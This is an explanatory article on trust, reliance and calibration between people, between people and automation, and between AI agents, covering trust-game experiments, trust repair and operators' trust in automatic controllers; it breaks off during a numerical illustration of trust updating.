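# Trust and reliance between people, between people and machines, and between AI agents

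## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Trust is an attitude that lets one party (the trustor) depend on another (the trustee) whose conduct it cannot fully check. Philosophers and psychologists have studied it mostly between people. Since the 1970s, engineers have asked whether something similar governs how operators use automatic controls. The question now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because people act on chatbots' answers and AI agents act on messages from other agents. AI agents are programs that pursue a task over several steps with little human direction.

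A patient who agrees to an operation depends on her surgeon. She will be unconscious while he works, and could not judge his technique even if she were awake. A driver in a strange town depends on a navigation system for the next turn. A software agent that makes purchases for a company depends on a seller's agent to tell it whether a batch of pumps meets the specification.

A surgeon's trustworthiness consists of his skill and care, which don't depend on what the patient thinks of him. Her trust is her attitude towards him, and her reliance is what she does, such as signing the consent form and lying down on the table. A patient can trust her surgeon but postpone the operation because she cannot leave work, or have doubts about the only surgeon within reach and go ahead anyway. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, describes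 a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on.

People can also rely on AI more than their stated trust would suggest. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. Survey answers about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

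The attitude of trust is harder to separate from the act of reliance in the case of the purchasing agent. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "artificial trust" when the trustor is an artificial agent. It describes multi-agent systems (groups of interacting agents) whose members estimate one another's reliability by methods modelled on human trust. In such software, the estimate can be treated as trust and the order the agent places as reliance, though the company bears the loss if the pumps are faulty.

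### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The most widely used definition of trust comes from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party.

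Vulnerability means that the trustor has something to lose. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. He risks little, so his cooperation is not a sign of trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Employees can predict that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will do so again, so they keep bad news from him. Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable, not the act of taking a risk, which also depends on how large the risk looks. The trustor's expectation is about a particular action, so a patient who would let a surgeon remove her appendix might not let him invest her savings.

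Earlier writers had proposed as many as ten qualities that make a person seem trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues reduce them to ability, benevolence and integrity, and note that these three parallel Aristotle's account of why listeners believe a speaker.

- Ability is skill within some domain. The surgeon has it for this operation, and perhaps not for explaining the operation to a frightened family.
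- Benevolence is the wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit. The surgeon has it if he cares how this patient fares.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Consistency alone does not supply it, since a surgeon who always recommends the most lucrative procedure is consistent.

The grounds for trust vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine it. A kind mentor who does not understand how the firm works can damage a protégé's career. If an employee confesses a mistake to an able and honest manager who has no attachment to her, the manager may use the confession to benefit the company at her expense.

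Ability applies well to software, since a tester can count how often the navigation system finds a good route and record in which towns it fails. But Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) write in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily with non-agentive software". The navigation system has no wishes about whether the driver arrives. Lee and See therefore describe automation by its performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose doesn't fully replace benevolence, because a system can serve its designers' purpose perfectly while that purpose is bad for the user. For example, a navigation system might take drivers past shops whose owners pay for the traffic.

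Part of integrity applies to AI agents better than benevolence does. Mayer and colleagues count agreement between a party's words and its actions as evidence of integrity, and a buyer can check this by comparing a selling agent's descriptions with the goods that arrive. The buyer's purchasing agent has no reason to expect benevolence from software that works for the seller.

People judge machines on moral grounds as well as on performance. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied the words people use about trust and found that they fall into two groups. Performance trust covers being reliable and capable, and moral trust covers being sincere and ethical. Wood gives the example of a targeting system that finds and hits enemy vehicles every time but ignores nearby civilians. A system that strikes less often because its designers built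 in restraint would score worse on performance but better on ethics, and a single trustworthiness rating would hide this difference, which a commander needs to know.

How much performance and morality each matter to trust depends on the machine. In a preprint cited by Everett and colleagues, which covered 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for systems such as Google Maps, and morality was the stronger indicator for systems such as autonomous killer drones. This only requires people to judge a machine as if it had good intentions, whether or not it does. Its developers do have intentions, and one questionnaire on trust in automation covers them directly with the item "The developers are trustworthy".

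### Whether machines can be trusted at all

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting a machine. The argument goes back to Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* illustrates the point with an alarm clock. Someone who relies on the clock and oversleeps may be disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed her or let her down in the way a friend would have by promising to wake her and not bothering.

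On this view, trust is reliance plus something more, which for Baier is an expectation of goodwill. A machine has no goodwill, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it. Some critics, whom Everett and colleagues quote, call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". These critics also warn that talking about trust in AI can shift blame for harm from developers to the product.

Philosophers still dispute details that affect how firmly the argument excludes machines. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers have ignored Baier's milder alternative to betrayal, being let down. Drivers do complain that an old car let them down, though perhaps only figuratively, so this reaction excludes machines less clearly than betrayal does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out objections to the goodwill account, which suggest that relying on goodwill is neither necessary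 nor sufficient for trust. People seem to trust strangers without presuming that the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

Dropping this condition does not by itself mean that machines can be trusted. Several rival theories require a moral commitment or an obligation instead, and present software seems to lack those too. The theories that could most easily include machines define trust as simply the judgment that relying on someone carries little risk. Critics object that this definition erases the difference between trust and reliance, which a theory of trust should explain.

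Everett and colleagues reply from psychology that even if AI cannot take part in a relationship of trust, experiments can still test whether people treat it as though it could. In another preprint they cite, participants accepted talk of trusting an AI as ordinary and sensible, but rejected the same wording about the moon or a number. The result shows an attitude that researchers can measure, though it does not refute Baier, since a whole population can speak loosely. The risks people accept because of this attitude are the same whether it is called trust or reliance. A patient who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice is in the same danger either way. Mayer and colleagues' definition already allows for trust in this sense, because it covers any identifiable party that the trustor *perceives* to act with volition.

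The philosophers' point still applies to blame. If a navigation system directs a driver down a boat ramp, the driver may reasonably resent the people who built, sold or failed to update it, but not the system itself.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

If people do trust machines, they may or may not have good reasons to. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2021) start with what the user trusts the system to do. They call this expectation a contract, even if it is unwritten. Examples include predicting correctly and treating applicants of different races alike. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it, and a person trusts the model if she believes it can and accepts the risk that it will fail.

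A user's trust in a model is warranted, on this account, when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether changing the model's capability would change the user's trust. If it would not, the trust is unwarranted. One example is trust based on a polished interface. Polished interfaces and accurate models tend to occur together because well-funded teams tend to produce both. But if the model got worse, the interface would look just as good, so a user who trusted the model because of its interface would see no reason to stop.

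Unwarranted trust can therefore turn out well. A driver who trusts a navigation system because it has a pleasant voice will still arrive if the maps happen to be accurate. But he has been lucky, because the voice will sound just as pleasant when the maps are out of date.

The philosophical literature makes a related distinction between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded trust, which is trust in someone or something that really is trustworthy. A patient who trusts an impostor because of forged certificates has justified trust that is not well-grounded. If a patient chooses an excellent surgeon because of the furniture in the waiting room, the trust is well-grounded but not justified, and Jacovi and colleagues would call it unwarranted.

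Their definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure users' trust, secretly make the model worse or better, and then measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. However, users can respond only to differences they can detect. If the worse model makes one extra error in a thousand cases, even an attentive user's trust will not change in an afternoon. Users must also have something at stake. Jacovi and colleagues observe that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, where they already know the answer and lose nothing by an error, measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

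### Calibrated trust and calibrated confidence

Whether trust is warranted depends on what caused it, while calibration concerns how much trust there is. Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and under-trust is trust that falls short of it.

| | Trustee reliable at the task | Trustee unreliable at the task |
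|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Calibrated trust: the driver follows good directions | Over-trust: the driver follows directions from an outdated map |
| **Low trust** | Under-trust: the driver ignores good directions and gets lost | Calibrated trust: the driver ignores the outdated map and reads the road signs |

Both errors have caused losses. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after its automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, which undermined the potential gains. Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of a system's capabilities, but Jacovi and colleagues use it for the belief that a trustee will not keep the contract. That belief may be correct, as in the bottom right cell of the table.

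A person's trust can match reliability on average without reflecting important differences in reliability. Lee and See therefore add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A driver with poor resolution trusts an excellent system barely more than a mediocre one. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part or the right moment, as when a driver trusts the system on motorways but doubts it near roadworks.

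People with well-calibrated trust can still make wrong decisions. A driver who correctly believes that 95% of the directions are good, and follows them all, will still take the wrong turn one time in twenty. Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard, which requires following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires checking whether each piece of advice was correct and whether the person followed it.

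Computer scientists use "calibrated" in a second sense, for a property of a model's own probability estimates. A model's confidence is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level:

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Calibration does not depend on what any user thinks, and it does not require the model to be accurate. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and each get 50 right. One attaches 50% confidence to every answer. The other attaches 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second gives a user a way to tell which answers to accept. A model no better than chance overall can still earn trust on particular cases if its users can see where it tends to be right, and Jacovi and colleagues mention calibrated probabilities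 as one way to achieve this.

A user's trust can be badly calibrated even when the model's confidence is well calibrated. Someone who ignores the second model's percentages and accepts all 100 answers over-trusts it on the 50 doubtful ones. A user can also have calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. If a chatbot attaches 99% confidence to every answer, but a user has learned from checking that about 70% of its answers on tax law are right, she can ignore the 99% and base her trust in those answers on the 70%.

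## How trust forms, breaks and recovers between people

Economists observe trust by having one stranger risk money on another. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the version that most later experiments copy. Researchers have since run it with tens of thousands of people, and recently with language models in place of people.

### The trust game

Each of two players starts with $10. The trustor sends any part of her $10 to the trustee, and the experimenter triples it on the way. The trustee then returns as much as he likes, and the game ends. If the trustor sends x and the trustee returns y, they finish with:

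trustor: 10 − x + y

trustee: 10 + 3x − y

Trust makes the pair richer. They leave with $20 between them if the trustor sends nothing and $40 if she sends everything. But a trustee who cares only about his own money returns nothing, however much he receives. A trustor who foresees this expects to finish with $10 minus whatever she sends, so if she also cares only about her own money, she sends nothing. Game theorists call this reasoning from the last move to the first "backward induction". Both players then leave with $10, when each could have had $20 if she had sent everything and he had returned $20 of the $30 he received.

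The trustor gains by sending x only if the trustee returns an amount y that is greater than x. Since the trustee receives 3x, he must return more than a third of it. If she sends $6, he receives $18 and must return more than $6.

Berg and colleagues removed the usual reasons for a selfish person to repay. The players interacted only once and stayed anonymous, even to the experimenters, so a trustee had no reputation to protect, wasn't bound by a contract and couldn't be punished.

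Even so, 30 of the 32 trustors sent something and five sent all $10, according to EconPort's handbook summary of the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, about 30% of the tripled sum, so the average trustor lost 50 cents. Trustees were sharply divided. Of the 28 whose trustors had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and another 12 returned more than the trustor had sent. Trustors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent $10 got back $10.20. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that trustors also lost money on average in many later experiments.

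In a second treatment, 28 new pairs read a summary of what the first 32 had done. Trustors sent an average of $5.36, almost the same as before, and trustees returned $6.46, giving the average trustor a profit of $1.10. The rise in repayments was significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence from so few pairs. The treatment more clearly strengthened the link between the amounts sent and the amounts returned.

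In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, trustors sent half of their money, and trustees returned 37% of the money available. The 37% figure doesn't show whether trustors made money, because in some games the money available included the trustee's own starting sum. People sent less when they played with a simulated counterpart. Hiding decisions from the experimenter had no significant effect, so people probably don't send money mainly to impress whoever is watching.

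Many of these experiments used students, but Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran the game online with 7,236 adults in samples representative of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the USA. Trustors sent 60% of their money, and only 5% sent nothing. People expected to get back 9 units on average if they sent 5 of their 10. When trustees decided what to return if they received that amount, they had 25 units available, including their own 10, and returned 37% of them, or slightly more than 9. On average, participants' expectations of strangers were accurate, though some expected only to break even or to lose money.

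### What the amount sent measures

Sending money in a trust game is an act of reliance, and trust is only one of the attitudes that could produce it. A generous trustor might send money as a gift, since each dollar she gives up brings the trustee three. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes an experiment in which the economist James Cox separated the two motives. One group played the ordinary game, and a second group made the same decision with partners who could not return anything. The first group sent $5.97 on average, and the second sent $3.63. About 60% of the money sent in the ordinary game therefore looks like generosity, and only the remaining $2.34 depends on hope of a return.

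Cox tested trustees in a similar way. They returned $4.94 on average when a trustor had chosen to send them money, but gave only $2.06 when they had received equivalent sums that nobody had chosen to send. He took the difference as a sign of reciprocity, the wish to repay trust. This result has not held up as well as the one for trustors. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the design online with Americans outside universities. Trustors again sent less when nothing could come back, but trustees did not give significantly less when nobody had chosen to trust them. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, had found the same pattern among online workers. Some of the money trustees return may therefore reflect ordinary generosity rather than a wish to repay trust.

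Researchers disagree about how much a trustor's expectations matter. In Ashraf et al.'s study of 359 students, only 36% of the trustors who sent money expected back more than they had sent, yet expectations still explained most of the variation in the amounts. Kovacs and colleagues found that generosity mattered more. The amount a person gave away in a separate game, where the recipient had no decision to make, explained about 10% of the variation in sending, while expected returns explained less than 5%. One reason for the disagreement may be the wording of the question. Ashraf et al. asked trustors what they expected back from the amount they had sent, and anyone who sends more can expect more. Kovacs and colleagues avoided this by asking everyone about the same amount, 5 units. All their measures together left 82% of the variation unexplained, so neither generosity nor expected returns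 predict well how much a particular person will send.

People's taste for risk is only weakly related to how much they trust others. In the six-country study, people who chose riskier lotteries sent only slightly more money, and some smaller studies found no relation, perhaps partly because losing money to a person feels different from losing it to chance. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser offered trustors a choice between a sure 10 units and trusting someone, which would pay 15 if the trustee honoured the trust and 8 if he abused it. Trusting pays better on average if the chance of honour is above 2/7, or about 29%. Participants stated the lowest chance they would accept, and they demanded a higher one when a person would decide the outcome than when a lottery would. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called this "betrayal aversion".

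Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found the opposite. Their participants could keep $5 or risk it for a chance of $10, knowing that 46% of trustees had chosen to honour trust. The gamble was worth only $4.60 on average, but 54% took it when it meant trusting a person, against 29% when it was a lottery with the same odds. Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that people dislike showing open distrust, which Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants could avoid because they were asked only for the minimum odds they would accept. Some of Fetchenhauer and Dunning's participants may also have trusted out of pity, since a trustee who was refused got nothing in their game but 10 units in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's. Pity alone does not explain the result, though, because the difference between trusting a person and playing the lottery disappeared when 80% of trustees were trustworthy.

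The wording of the instructions changes behaviour as well. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe trust games among Maasai participants, half of which the experimenter called *osotua*, after a bond in which people give freely to someone in need. Both trustors and trustees transferred less when the game had that name. The players understood the exchange as a response to need, but a researcher who did not know the word might have concluded that the bond reduced trust.

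Surveys are an even less direct measure. The standard question asks whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one "can't be too careful". An early comparison by Edward Glaeser and colleagues found that the answers did not predict how much people sent, but did predict how much they returned as trustees, perhaps because trustworthy people assume that others are like them. Kovacs and colleagues did find a correlation of 0.13 between answers and sending, which means the answers account for less than 2% of the variation in behaviour. The wording of the question is partly to blame, since a person can believe that most people are honest and still be careful. Country averages are less affected by individual noise, and *Measures of interpersonal trust*, an OECD working paper, reports a significant correlation between surveys and experiments at that level. Surveys may therefore help to compare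 societies even though they are poor predictors of how much an individual will trust a stranger.

### How repetition supports trust

People usually depend on someone they expect to meet again, which gives even a selfish trustee a reason to behave well. Suppose a trustor sends $10 each round, the money is tripled to $30 before it reaches the trustee, and he returns half. He gains $15 a round, but if he ever keeps the whole $30, she stops sending him money for good.

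His choice depends on how much he values the future. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar in the next round is worth to him now. If he honours her trust for ever, his gains are worth:

15 + 15δ + 15δ² + … = 15 / (1 − δ)

If the trustee abuses trust, he gets 30 once and nothing after. Honouring it earns him 15 every round, which is at least as good when 15 / (1 − δ) ≥ 30, where δ is how much he values a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. This means δ must be at least 0.5.

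A low δ can reflect impatience or doubt that there will be a next round. A trader who values next month's income as much as this month's, but sees only a 40% chance of meeting the customer again, has a δ of 0.4 and does better by cheating.

If the trustee returns a share s of the tripled sum, he keeps 30(1 − s) each round, and the same calculation gives δ ≥ s. A trustor who demands two-thirds of the money therefore needs a more patient partner than one who accepts half. She loses money if s is below a third, so two selfish players can profitably keep up full trust in this way only if δ is above a third.

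The threat works only if the trustor can detect abuse and is willing to stop sending. It also fails if both players know which round is the last. A selfish trustee will keep everything in that round, so the trustor sends nothing. The trustee then has nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Real players respond to their partners, though they don't reason all the way back from the last round. Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025), in *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, combined 68 studies with 8,285 participants and compared what people sent in the first and last rounds. The share that partners returned had by far the strongest influence on how much sending changed. The results imply that people with no particular prior impression of their partner sent more over time if the partner returned more than about 42% of the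 multiplied sum, and less if the partner returned a smaller share. Age, gender and the number of rounds made no significant difference.

People who played against other people reduced the amount they sent more by the end than those who played against pre-programmed responses. Duncan and colleagues attribute this to players cashing in during the last rounds, as earlier experiments had observed. Their direct test was less clear, because telling players the number of rounds had no significant effect across the studies. They could obtain usable data from only 83 of the 148 eligible articles, and one statistical test suggested that studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

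### Other sources of trust

Repeated dealings cannot explain why people trust someone they have just met. In *How and why humans trust*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023) reviewed 338 studies, many of workplaces and teams, and calculated how strongly various factors correlate with a person's judgement that someone is trustworthy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Factor | Correlation with perceived trustworthiness | Samples |
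|---|---|---|
| Membership of the same group | 0.57 | 13 |
| Trustee's expertise | 0.41 | 14 |
| Trustee's reliability | 0.32 | 11 |
| Trustee's reputation | 0.27 | 4 |
| Trustor's general propensity to trust | 0.22 | 10 |
| Frequency of interaction | 0.16 | 10 |
| Length of time together | 0.10 | 22 |

A person's general disposition to trust matters most when they know little about the other person. A trusting person may lend a stranger her phone while a wary one refuses, but both will soon revise their views of a colleague who never returns what he borrows. Disposition to trust is also a poor predictor of whether a person deserves trust. In one experiment where people played both sender and trustee, those who sent at least half of their money were no more generous as trustees than those who sent less.

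Direct experience affects trust through what people learn from it. Time spent together is only weakly related to trust, while expertise and reliability are much more strongly related to it. People who work with an unreliable colleague for ten years, for example, have good evidence that they shouldn't rely on him.

Shared membership has the highest correlation in the table, but results varied greatly between samples, and the direction is unclear. People may trust members of their own group, or come to feel part of a group because they trust its members. Controlled games suggest that a partner's conduct can matter more than membership. Duncan and colleagues analysed eight studies in which groups differed by ethnicity, nationality or political belief. People adjusted to what partners returned, with no consistent difference between insiders and outsiders. Friendship may be harder to override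 than group membership. In one experiment, people trusted a friend more than a stranger or a computer even though all three returned money at the same pre-programmed rate.

Reputation lets a trustor use other people's experience. If the trustee in the repeated game meets a different trustor each round, no single trustor can punish him later. But if each victim tells the others, he still loses all future income by cheating, and the condition δ ≥ 0.5 still applies. Gossip can thus discipline a trader whom each villager meets only once. This works only if people pass on accurate reports, and a rival may spread false ones. Online marketplaces replace much of this talk with computed scores. Among the factors manipulated in experiments, Hancock and colleagues found that reputation and the closeness of the two people most strongly predicted perceived trustworthiness. That finding rests on 60 results,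 compared with 2,125 for the correlations.

Institutions such as courts, licensing boards and banks support trust by making it less rewarding to abuse. In the example above, a trustee gains an extra $15 by keeping the whole $30. If the fine a court would impose, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds $15, even a selfish trustee who will never meet the trustor again does better to repay. This allows a customer to buy from a shop she does not know, though she depends more on the court than on the shopkeeper's character. Institutions can also vouch for ability. A patient who cannot assess her surgeon's technique can rely on the board that examined him, as long as the board does its job.

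Temporary teams have little time to build trust gradually. The members of an operating team may have met that morning, and a film crew breaks up when the shooting ends. Debra Meyerson and colleagues introduced the term "swift trust" in 1996 for the trust that forms in such groups. Members begin by acting as though they trusted one another, then check how their colleagues perform and adjust. Roles help them to start. An anaesthetist who has never met the nurse beside her knows what a theatre nurse does and that the hospital checked this one's qualifications. The team must still be able to cope if a member turns out to be unfit for the job.

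### Why one betrayal can outweigh several kept promises

Bad conduct often lowers trust by more than good conduct raises it. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, Paul Slovic (1993) asked students how news reports about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Reports of bad conduct had much larger effects than reports of good conduct. Slovic noted that failures tend to be visible events, such as an accident or a lie, while success often consists of nothing happening. The comparison is imperfect because there is no obvious way to pair good and bad reports of equal importance, and the students were predicting their reactions to imaginary news.

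It can be rational for one failure to lower trust more than one success raises it. Suppose someone thinks a new partner is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist. An honest partner repays 95% of the time and fails only by accident. An opportunist repays 70% of the time to keep people's trust. One repayment raises the probability that the partner is honest from 50% to 58%, since an opportunist would probably have repaid too. One failure lowers it from 50% to 14%. After that failure, the partner must repay six times in a row before the probability is back above 50%.

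A bad reputation can also weaken the effect of later good conduct on trust. In 13 of the studies that Duncan and colleagues reviewed, participants received information about a partner's morality or earlier behaviour before the game. When that information was negative, changes in how much the partner returned had only about a third as much effect on how much participants sent as they did with a neutral partner. This did not hold across all 68 studies, but that analysis combined moral information with other influences, such as friendship and group membership.

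The kind of failure also matters, and Mayer and colleagues' distinction between ability and integrity helps explain why. Skilled accountants sometimes make mistakes, so one error is weak evidence that an accountant lacks skill. But an honest accountant does not knowingly file a false return to please a client, so doing it even once is strong evidence of dishonesty. Years of honest returns are weaker evidence of honesty, because a dishonest accountant would also file honest returns when she had nothing to gain from lying.

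### Apology, denial and compensation

Whether a violation concerns competence or integrity also affects which responses repair trust. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed participants a job interview with an accountant whom a former employer had accused of filing an incorrect tax return. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, and in others of breaking them on purpose. She then either apologised or denied responsibility. Apology restored more trust when the accusation concerned competence, and denial restored more when it concerned integrity.

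An apology admits guilt and promises improvement. People readily believe that an accountant can learn the tax rules, so the promise does a lot to restore trust. They are slower to believe that a dishonest person has become honest, so after dishonesty the admission does more harm than the promise can undo. Denial avoids the admission, but it is risky for someone who is guilty. When evidence of guilt emerged later, accountants who had apologised kept more trust than those who had denied the accusation.

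These results describe what persuades people, which may not be what they should believe. If people believe a guilty accountant's denial and trust him or her again, that trust is unwarranted. The participants were also judging a stranger on film, with none of their own money at stake.

In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied how trust recovers in a repeated trust game where participants could lose money. After a partner behaved badly, trust recovered if he then behaved well for several rounds, and it recovered faster if he promised to change. But when the partner had also deceived participants about what he would do, trust never fully recovered during the experiment, even after a promise, an apology and a run of good behavior.

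In *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002) examined how cooperation recovers after one player has exploited another. Apologies and explanations helped somewhat, and offers of compensation helped significantly more. The amount mattered less than whether the offender offered any, which suggests that people wanted a sign of the offender's intentions as well as their money back.

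## How people learn to trust a machine

Research on trust in machines began with industrial operators, who had to decide when to let an automatic controller run a process and when to take over by hand. In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might guide this choice, as it guides people's dealings with one another. Bonnie Muir developed this idea into a theory in the 1980s.

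Muir drew on a study of couples by John Rempel and colleagues. In their account, people first trust a partner whose behaviour they can predict, then come to see the partner as dependable, and eventually have faith in the partner even in situations the couple has never faced. Muir expected operators to go through the same stages with a machine. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), she advised designers to help users correct trust that is too high or too low and decide which tasks to hand over, rather than encourage as much trust as possible.

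### The pasteurisation experiments

Muir and the psychologist Neville Moray tested the theory with a simulated plant for pasteurising milk, and Moray's doctoral student John Lee ran further experiments with a similar plant. Operators had to keep the milk flowing and heat it properly. They could control parts of the plant themselves or leave them to automatic controllers, some of which developed faults. They also rated their trust in the controllers as they worked.

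Muir and Moray found that operators' behavior mostly matched these ratings. Operators used automation they trusted, took over from automation they distrusted, and checked a controller less often the more they trusted it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the controller seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't harm the plant's output.

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effects of a fault spread over several trials, so trust took time to fall and time to return. According to Lee and See, trust recovered after a temporary fault, but after a permanent one it kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

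The predictability of a fault mattered at least as much as its size. A small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one. An operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers 10% too little by asking for a little more, but she can't do this for a pump that sometimes delivers too little and sometimes too much. A fault in one controller also did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

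Operators weighed their trust in the controller against their confidence in their own skill, and those who doubted their skill were more inclined to leave the work to the machine. John Lee built a statistical model from each operator's trust, self-confidence and general bias for or against automation. The model explained 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers, and also described their behaviour in a further experiment with different faults.

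Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that operators took over by hand when a fault disabled automatic control. But when a disturbance disrupted their manual control, very few switched to automatic, and some kept controlling the plant by hand until it failed catastrophically.

### Performance, process and purpose

For Muir and Moray's operators, faith mattered most at the start and predictability came last, the reverse of what Muir had predicted. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they had seen it do much, so they had grounds for faith but no record from which to judge its predictability. Lee and See therefore treat the stages as three kinds of evidence, which can arrive in any order.

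Suppose an automatic controller has kept a dairy's milk at the right temperature for a month. This record is evidence of its performance. An engineer then explains that the controller measures temperature only where the milk leaves the heater, so it reacts late when a cold batch comes in. Her explanation is evidence about its process. The operator also learns that the manufacturer designed the controller for milk, while the dairy plans to run cream through it tomorrow. That is evidence about its purpose, and it gives him a reason for caution that a month of good results with milk could not.

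People use one kind of evidence about a machine to fill gaps in another. An operator who sees good results may assume that the method is sound, and one who knows what a machine is for may assume that it does the job. People trust a machine less when the evidence conflicts, for instance when it performs well but behaves in ways they did not expect.

Lee and See argue that trust is more robust when it rests on several kinds of evidence. If the controller fails on a cold batch, an operator who knows only its record cannot tell which batches are at risk and may stop trusting it with any of them, while one who also knows where it measures temperature can still trust it with ordinary batches. In one experiment by Victor Riley, people continued to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be the better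 choice, because its users can understand when to rely on it.

Later work did not reproduce the order in which Muir and Moray's operators developed trust. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with 12 male students and a newly programmed plant. Dependability was the best predictor of their trust throughout. Twelve people are too few to be conclusive, but she found similar results with engineering students and with users of partly automated cars. The results fit Lee and See's view that trust in machines does not develop in a fixed sequence of stages.

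### How trust and use affect each other

In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and the person's confidence in doing the task herself. Learned trust comes from experience, including what she has heard about a machine before using it. The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) places this framework among the main accounts in the field.

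A driver who buys a navigation system has some disposition to trust it before she switches it on. Beltrão and colleagues measured attitudes at this stage by showing 938 people short videos about police facial recognition or payment by face, then asking how much they trusted the technology. They caution that it is uncertain how well such attitudes predict behaviour. A trusting disposition does not necessarily make people careless. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%.

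A driver's first impression of a machine may come from a friend's opinion or an early trip. Second-hand reports can affect people's trust more than what the machine does. People respond more slowly to an alarm that often sounds for no reason, but experimenters counteracted this by spreading word that false alarms were rarer than they were. Early experience also has a lasting effect. When a system starts out unreliable and then improves, people trust it less than its later performance justifies.

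Whether a driver uses a navigation system depends on her situation as well as her trust in it. In a city she knows, she can plan her own route and needs directions less. One study found that a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one.

If a driver follows her navigation system's directions, she can see whether they work and revise her trust, which changes how much she uses the system on the next trip. If she switches it off, she gets no new evidence, so she won't find out about any improvement the next map update may bring. Lee and See suggest this is one reason operators' trust did not fully recover when a controller's reliability improved.

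High trust can also sustain itself. A driver who trusts the system checks it less, so she may miss some of its mistakes and trust it more than she should. This contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

People can learn whether to trust some machines without relying on them. A driver can leave the navigation system running, take her own route and compare it with the system's. An operator cannot do this with a pump controller, because he can see how it performs only by letting it run the pump.

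### An illustration of how trust changes

A simple rule shows how these effects combine. Its numbers are invented, though two of its features match the experiments: trust changes gradually, and failures affect it more than successes. Let T be a driver's trust in her navigation system, from 0 to 1. After each trip, it changes as follows:

after a failure: new trust = T − 0.3T

after a success: new trust = T + 0.1(1 − T)

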